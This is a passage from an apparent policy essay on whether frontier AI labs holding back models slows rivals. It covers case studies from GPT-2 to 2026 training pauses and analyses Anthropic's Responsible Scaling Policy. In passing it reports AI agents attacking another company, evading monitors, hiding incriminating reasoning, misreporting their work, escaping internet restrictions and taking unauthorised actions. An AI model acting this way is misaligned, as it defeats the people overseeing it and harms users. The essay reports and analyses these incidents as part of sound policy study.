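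Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's judgments about itself, with mixed results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in a private version of the report it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

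People know about these errors because Anthropic gave METR access, and a less careful company might look better by keeping its records closed. The reviews show that Anthropic's account of its own caution needs checking, but they don't show that it is less careful than its rivals.

### Money and judgement

A company at the frontier needs enormous revenue to stay there. Matuschak complained in his notes on *Core Views* that Anthropic hadn't discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face pressure to accelerate. That pressure has grown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking for a slower race is winning it, is preparing to go public, and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

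Motives are especially hard to judge when safety and profit favour the same decision, as when Anthropic cut details from METR's report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster. Both reasons are probably true, and an outsider can't tell which one led to the cuts.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also wants binding laws, because he thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Critics see this as an attempt to shape those laws in the company's favour. Looking at which rules burden Anthropic more than its competitors would make that suspicion easier to assess.

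Amodei's most important assurance is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out, or why he would then act on it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be practically impossible, everything might look fine until very powerful systems existed, and the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that it should assume it could be in that situation until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. By that standard, Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible does not justify carrying on unless he has evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the company.

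### A lead too short to use

A careful developer that is ahead of its competitors can, in principle, use its lead to work on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 after about six weeks. If Anthropic paused until its lead ran out, it would gain a small fraction of that year or two.

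This is presumably why embedded evaluators were the only step in his September plan that Anthropic took alone, and why limits on speed depend on other companies and governments. The lead then matters less for the time it provides than for the influence it gives Anthropic over a common rule. That is a reasonable strategy, but the case for taking part then depends on rivals agreeing to something. If they never do, Anthropic will have added to the race without slowing it.

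The lead over China is longer, and Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

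Another problem, according to The New Indian Express, is that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, the trailing state stops racing when it starts to fear a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

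### How to tell a moderating company from an accelerating one

Good intentions are compatible with either role, so the useful evidence is about what changes when the company acts.

| Evidence | Moderating | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' schedules after its releases | Unchanged, or with more time for testing | Earlier releases and shorter tests |
| Practices that rivals copy | Some that cost them time or sales | Only cheap ones |
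| Effect of AI on its research | Safety work speeds up at least as much as capabilities | Capabilities speed up more |
| What it does when ahead | Waits, or uses the time for safety | Releases the next model as soon as it can |
| Its promise to stop | States in advance what would trigger it, and outsiders can check | Leaves the decision to its executives |

Rivals' schedules would be the most informative evidence because they bear directly on Premise 4, but release dates alone don't show why a company released when it did. A rival may have planned an early launch for months, and two companies may hurry because both have bought the same new chips. Evaluators inside OpenAI and Google could record why a release date changed and whether anyone cut a test to meet it.

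METR could also extend its study to safety research. The study measured how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, but a doubling of that rate means something different if the company's ability to detect and correct dangerous behaviour has also doubled. Amodei's reason for slowing down is that risk prevention needs time to keep up, which implies he doesn't think it has kept up.

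## What happened when companies held back

If the replacement argument is right, when a company withholds a model, a rival should soon release something similar, and no other company should follow its example. By December 2026, companies had withheld, delayed or cancelled enough models to compare that prediction with what happened. The relevant facts in each case are what the company held back and for how long, what it lost by doing so, how soon a rival caught up, and whether any other company also held back.

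### GPT-2 and the chatbots before ChatGPT

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei was leading the research team behind GPT-2 when OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI released larger and larger versions of the model but didn't publish the full one until November. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

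The copy did less damage to OpenAI's plan than it might seem, because OpenAI wanted time to look for misuse and got most of that time before the copy appeared. The case is also a poor guide to what would happen now, because two people with $50,000 cannot copy a frontier model and only a few large companies could build a replacement.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, did follow OpenAI's example. He said in June 2019 that he had trained his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He thought somebody would eventually build an especially dangerous model, and that holding it back would only work if other people were used to respecting such decisions, though he didn't think GPT-2 was such a model. His restraint had little effect, since Gokaslan and Cohen published two months later and his own copy turned out to be weaker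 than the original. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published open models along the lines of GPT-3.

Google held back for longer. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered the public only a small demonstration before 2023. Its motives were mixed. Chatbots often produced false or offensive answers, and Google, with its very profitable search engine, had more to lose from them than a start-up did. Two of the chatbots' main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded a competitor, Character.AI, where they could release a chatbot.

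Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and by the following March both Google and Anthropic had released chatbots. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders had hurried partly because of a rumour that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is true, they were reacting to a model without knowing that Anthropic had decided not to release it, so a company that holds back in private can apparently still speed up its rivals.

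### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. On 7 April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to be able to use Mythos first. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, was also a partner.

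Some outsiders with nothing to gain from the decision agreed with it. On the same day, the software developer Simon Willison published a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws had become the slow part. The number of flaws the partners repaired before attackers had comparable tools would therefore be a better measure of what the delay achieved than the number found.

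In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It released a safer version later that month. Its engineers may have made quick progress, or the company may have settled for weaker safeguards than it had described. Since then, the public has had access to Claude Fable, and vetted organisations have had access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that in version 5.2 these are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic now withholds mainly the model's most dangerous skills from the public, rather than the whole model as it did in the spring.

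Soon after the June release, the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. It later lifted the controls. The Next Web saw a paradox in a company warning about its models, releasing them anyway and then having the White House shut them down. The episode matters here mainly because it makes it harder to say how long Anthropic's own decision kept the model from the public.

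In October, Amodei wrote in reply to a critic that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing Mythos to everyone would have made more economic sense. thezvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei gave no figure for lost revenue, and he was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions have disadvantaged the company but thinks other considerations forced several of them. For Mythos, one such consideration may have been the expense of running it. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, roughly three times its current price for Mythos 5.2. It may not have been able to serve millions of customers in April even if it had wanted to.

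Rivals caught up within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and seven months after it first had such a model. By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to reach this level within six to 12 months, so the first did so a little early.

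People who make the replacement argument without considering timing leave out those months. Someone else did build a comparable model, but only after thousands of flaws had been found. Withholding Mythos did not entirely prevent unauthorised access, though. Tech Trenches points out that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

There is some evidence that OpenAI copied the restricted release of Mythos. It limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, which Semafor likened to the Mythos release, and it offers GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has approved. OpenAI copied the practice of releasing a dangerous model to defenders first, but nobody responded to Mythos by declining to train such a model.

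Rivals didn't copy Anthropic's other restrictions so readily. Amodei writes that its safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy biologists, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Rivals may have been more willing to copy a defenders-first release because it lasts only a few months, while a company with a strict filter loses customers for as long as the filter stays in place.

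### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's first slowdown came after an accident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a separate model, Astra. Its own policy required it to slow development at that level until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company told the White House beforehand.

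In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. Its agents had misbehaved in reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety.

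OpenAI described the cost as great but gave no total. The known figures are small for a company of its size. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing bill for the work it monitors. The lost research time probably mattered more, but no one outside the company can estimate its value.

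OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, then released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was much harder to trick into misbehaving than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often for serious misbehaviour. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It was less likely to write incriminating details in its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring and said it was still investigating. The pause improved the safeguards, but when it ended, OpenAI had not shown that every worrying trend had stopped.

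Anthropic appeared to follow, disclosing at the start of September that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second leading company to reveal such a pause. Anthropic used the time to better isolate its test environments and deploy real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned some pretraining researchers to work on safeguards.

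But Anthropic had its own accidents to respond to. In late July it learned of two, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had begun moving engineers in April, before any of this. So Anthropic may have paused for the same kind of reason as OpenAI, rather than because OpenAI had paused. The order of their public announcements doesn't show which company stopped first.

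Two critics thought such pauses would not be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

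Later in September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October and integrate into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users, according to the Cyprus Mail.

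OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to a genuine refusal. OpenAI could have released the model, considered doing so, and gave a reason for cancelling that would count against releasing even a profitable product. But a coding agent that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so commercial judgement and safety favoured the same decision. Jain also said the bar is especially high when OpenAI ships a model to users, so OpenAI's own researchers may still have had access to it.

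OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a better Astra. Google and Anthropic both released strong models in the meantime. OpenAI's stated reason for cancelling the earlier version applied only to that version, so the cancellation was never going to stop the series.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause followed further security failures. In one, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Webtekno adds that it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

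### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Unlike in the previous case, the company says no accident prompted the delay. It will continue if Amodei is not satisfied by January. He said the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

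Of all the cases here, this one stops work at the earliest stage. A company that delays a release can still use the model internally, but a model that nobody has pretrained cannot leak or help with research. However, delaying pretraining doesn't affect what the company sells this quarter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is not good evidence that investors approved of the delay, because the stock was also joining a set of global indexes at the close of trading, which obliged some funds to buy it.

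The second measure limits internal use. Once Anthropic has trained a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors, though safety and security work are exempt. The delay is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

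The 14-day waiting period is short, and it slows research by even less than 14 days because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 20% faster than the old one, a hypothetical figure, waiting 14 days for it would lose 2.8 days of research at the old pace. The rule would matter more if a new model made research several times faster, which is the situation Amodei fears.

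Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the most dangerous levels of capability. Six two-week waits add up to 84 days, and even that overstates the delay if Anthropic's researchers keep working with older models throughout. A defender could reply that a new model's faults are least understood in its first two weeks, so a short wait might prevent a disproportionate share of the trouble, depending on how much evaluators can learn in that time.

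Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Freedom Bunker quotes a reaction contrasting Google's progress with Amodei's call for the government to step in. All four models came out before Amodei's announcement, so they are not evidence that Google ignored Anthropic's example or took advantage of it. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in a filing for investors on 26 October, shortly before two of the releases, but three weeks is too short to build and test a frontier model. Google had also already pretrained the models it was releasing, whereas Anthropic was delaying pretraining. Only Google's next pretraining run will show whether it follows Anthropic, and Google may not say when that run begins.

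OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They announced no new delay, but their complaint that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies meet comparable standards is worth taking seriously, because a company can't follow another's example without knowing about it.

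### Refusing a customer

A company that turns away a customer has already built the model, so its refusal affects only who supplies that customer. By early 2026 the American military was using Claude on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The second objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

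On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with its models for classified work. This case fits the replacement argument better than any other.

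The terms are less clear. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After public criticism, it added wording about surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic. If the limits are as strong as OpenAI says, Anthropic's stand may have helped make them a normal part of such contracts. If they amount to a promise to follow existing law, the Pentagon got what Anthropic had refused. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without the full contract and some knowledge of how the military applies it.

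Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, as Semafor noted in its report on Astra.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic's public stance could have seriously damaged its future. The risk was real because the designation might have frightened off every customer that also worked for the military. But nine months later Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record. This is some encouragement for executives who expect a refusal to ruin their company, although a smaller company with fewer commercial customers might not have survived.

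In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and it let the contract lapse in 2019.

After Google's refusal, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most prominent. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Google's largest competitors, said publicly that they would go on working with the military. In February 2025, about seven years after the refusal, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Still, the refusal spared Google's staff from work that many of them thought was wrong, which is what some of them had mainly asked for.

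At Google, executives gave way after employees objected, while at Anthropic the chief executive himself refused. This difference may affect how long a refusal lasts, because executives who gave way under pressure can change course once the pressure is gone.

Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to do this and is still the only one, and that the company has given up significant short-term business as a result. The customers can presumably buy from other American companies or from Chinese ones, so here too the refusal mainly changes who supplies them.

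### The results compared

| Case | What the company held back | How long | Known cost | Rival's equivalent | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Full model | February to November 2019 | Small | Outsiders' copy in August | Leahy |
| LaMDA (Google) | Public chatbot | May 2021 to March 2023 | Lost the lead in chatbots | ChatGPT in November 2022 | Anthropic also held back, for its own reasons |
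| First Claude (Anthropic) | Public chatbot | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Lost the chance to be first | ChatGPT in November 2022 | Nobody, as few people knew |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | General release | February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | GPT-6 Astra by September | OpenAI, in how it released Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delays and extra computing | Unclear | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
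| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Release | For good, but a successor came in November | A missed October release | Google and Anthropic released strong models by November | Nobody clearly |
| Next Claude (Anthropic) | Pretraining | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Unknown | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Pentagon (Anthropic) | Two military uses | Since February 2026 | Government business | OpenAI, the same day | OpenAI said it had similar limits |
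| Project Maven (Google) | Renewal of a contract | From 2019, with the wider pledge dropped in 2025 | One contract | Palantir and others | Not Microsoft or Amazon |

In every case where enough time has passed to judge, rivals eventually supplied an equivalent. They took from a few hours in the Pentagon case to about 18 months in the LaMDA case. This fits the earlier suggestion that a refusal causes a longer delay the earlier it comes in a model's development, although with so few cases the pattern could be a coincidence.

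When other developers followed, they mostly copied a manner of release or a short pause. No company in the table abandoned a whole line of models. Each either planned to release something similar later or refused only particular uses, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how rivals would respond if a frontier developer stopped for good.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders have no test for a pause in training comparable to trying to buy a model to confirm that a company isn't selling it. To check Anthropic's six-week pause, they would need to know when it had planned to start, what work stopped, what continued, and when pretraining began. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside saw the November date or will see the January one. Anthropic alone also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

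The one piece of independent support is Anthropic's October filing, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed a new base model by more than a month to better protect the weights against theft. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such documents, so even Tech Trenches, which is scornful about the announcement, believes that something was delayed. The filing doesn't establish the reason for the delay. A company might be glad to wait if its new chips were late or if it needed its existing ones to serve customers. Such a delay would cost it very little, and it could truthfully say that it had used the time for safety.

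Outsiders wouldn't learn much from measuring electricity use at the data centres either. Even if the chips were running at full power, a company could be keeping its word to postpone pretraining and using them to serve customers or train other models. OpenAI carried on with smaller runs during its August pause.

The 14-day rule is harder still to check, because it depends on what researchers are trying to do. A researcher who uses a new model to find out why it makes mistakes may be doing safety research, improving the next model, or both. Anthropic decides how to classify the work. Tech Trenches complains that no one has promised to log which jobs use the new model during the waiting period, or to publish the log. It compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which one of its author's own agents ignored twice.

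More disclosure by a company helps only up to a point. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text and proposes using them as a basis for limits on capability. Webtekno points out that outsiders can't verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's own private code.

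Evaluators inside the companies could check most of this. They could see the original schedule and the records of which jobs ran on which model, then report whether the company had kept to its plan without revealing trade secrets in the report. But thezvi noted that they still lack some of the access they were promised, and the schedule for the next model is presumably among the things companies most want to protect. Rivals especially need to know that schedule before they can safely slow down too.

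### Why a few cases cannot settle causes

Even perfect information about these pauses would not show for certain what they caused. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training last summer, but both had just lost control of agents. Several of the executives responsible had also joined employees of frontier companies in signing a letter that asked for a way to slow development, and a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI credited the letter with the pauses. Both explanations fit the timing just as well as the idea that one company copied the other does.

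The cases are also a biased sample, because we know about them only through a company's announcement, a rival's copy of the model or a newspaper report. If a developer quietly drops a dangerous idea and nobody else thinks of it, the refusal has succeeded completely but will never appear in a table like the one above. Failed refusals are easier to notice because the replacement model is public. On the other hand, companies choose which pauses to publicise and have reason to pick the ones that make them look good.

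Tech Trenches points out that the industry's warnings in 2026 kept arriving close to a product launch or a fundraising event. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released a major model or took a step towards its share offering in June, September, October and November, so almost anything it said in those months would have been close to one or the other. The timing would be stronger evidence of planning if the company had stopped talking about risk in months when it did neither.

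It is also unclear how rivals would have behaved if a company hadn't held back. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February, competitors could have trained their models on its answers and might have caught up by early summer, in which case restricting it delayed them. But Anthropic also showed competitors what was possible and gave them a target when it announced in April that a model could find flaws in every major operating system. Both effects are plausible, and given when GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 appeared, either effect could have been larger.

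The pauses in training were also short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and Anthropic's six, both less than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, so a rival had little to lose by ignoring or copying them. No frontier developer has tried stopping for two years. A company that did would lose far more, and might have a much larger effect on whether the others slowed down or sped up.

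## Promises to stop, and the condition that rivals stop too

Companies announced the pauses of 2026 while they were happening or afterwards. A promise made in advance could do more, because rivals can plan around it. Such a promise can be unilateral, to hold back whatever competitors do, or conditional, to hold back only if they do too. Anthropic's policy came close to a unilateral promise until February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause alone. By the end of the year, most executives calling for slower progress wanted their rivals to slow down as well.

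### Signing without going first

If two companies each sincerely promise to stop once the other has stopped, both will keep building. An assurance contract avoids this by letting companies sign one at a time and binding them all at once when enough have signed. A group of American states has an agreement of this kind, under which each will give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. It takes effect only when the members hold a majority of the electoral votes, so states that join early give up nothing until then.

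In the earlier stag hunt, a developer gets 4 if both stop, 1 if both build, and 0 if it stops alone. A developer that simply stops risks getting 0, so stopping makes sense only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop too. If it signs an assurance contract instead, it gets 4 if the rival signs and 1 if the rival doesn't. It would get 1 by not signing, so signing can't leave it worse off, however little it trusts the rival.

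The contract removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but not the temptation to cheat. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by building in secret once the contract took effect, so the signatories would also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than the gain from it.

Deciding how many signatures to require is harder. If four companies could build a dangerous model and all four must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nearly three decades later some still had not. If only three of the four companies have to sign, each would rather be the fourth, free to build while the others wait. A sensible rule might be to require signatures only from the leading companies and any others that could catch up during the pause. A six-week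 pause among the three leading American companies could leave out a laboratory that is three months behind, but a two-year pause could not.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. If a model became dangerously capable before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait.

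Many people took this as a promise to stop even if rivals did not, but there was an exception. METR, an evaluator that helped devise such policies, had suggested in 2023 that a company might continue if other developers' progress was unacceptably dangerous, provided it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its model would then add little to the risk. This is the replacement argument, but Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

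There is no public record of the policy causing a pause. The policy's clearest effect came in May 2025, when Anthropic released a new model with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

### What version 3 changed

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 on 24 February, it argued that the danger from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

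Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument depends heavily on who would lead if a developer paused. If Anthropic had paused in February, OpenAI and Google would have set the pace, and both had their own safety policies. A developer with very weak protections sets the pace only if it is already close to the frontier, or if every more careful developer stops long enough for it to catch up.

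Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments. The company still promises to keep up its protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish reports on the risks of its models. It also promises to set public safety goals, but describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

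What remains of the promise to wait is in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists three situations in which competitors affect what the company must do:

- Anthropic is ahead. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
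- Competitors are careful. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could introduce it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model meets the threshold for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

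The appendix omits the most worrying case, in which several rivals have such models and one of them is careless. None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to wait in that case. The promise to wait while ahead can hardly apply either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another within weeks, so Anthropic can't have clear evidence that neither rival will soon catch up. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That is true, but rivals can't base their plans on a pause that Anthropic hasn't committed to.

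### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the original idea with METR and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He argues that the old promise had begun to distort the company's judgement. The policy implied that models above the higher thresholds would need protection from theft by the best-resourced governments. He thought Anthropic could not achieve this in the time it was likely to have unless it paused, potentially for years. So staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds. He doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

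His other main argument is that there is a large grey zone in which a company can't show its model is safe and can't convince anyone else it is dangerous. He expects that a company that stopped there would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone might sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone can describe the circumstances well enough beforehand to promise it.

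Karnofsky's reasoning differs slightly from the policy's. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, which suggests that the companies would all stop if they could trust each other. Karnofsky doubts this because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an assurance contract would never get enough signatures, and only a law could slow those companies down.

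The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Conditional restraint works only if rivals believe the promise, and they have less reason to believe a company that has already withdrawn one as it became clear what it would have to give up to keep it. Karnofsky replies that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that withdrawing the promise at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal.

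His point about distorted judgement also helps his case less than it seems to. Examiners would mark more honestly if nobody could fail, but the exam would then have less effect on who gets a licence. Outside reviewers could reduce the pressure that distorts judgement without removing the consequence of failing, though in February Anthropic had little experience of using them.

Events since then give each side some support. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November though no promise required it to, so a company can hold back without a binding rule. But OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its own policy required it to, after admitting that it could not rule out a critical level of danger. Karnofsky would have predicted strong pressure to deny that possibility, though OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which made a denial less believable.

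### The exits in OpenAI's and Google's policies

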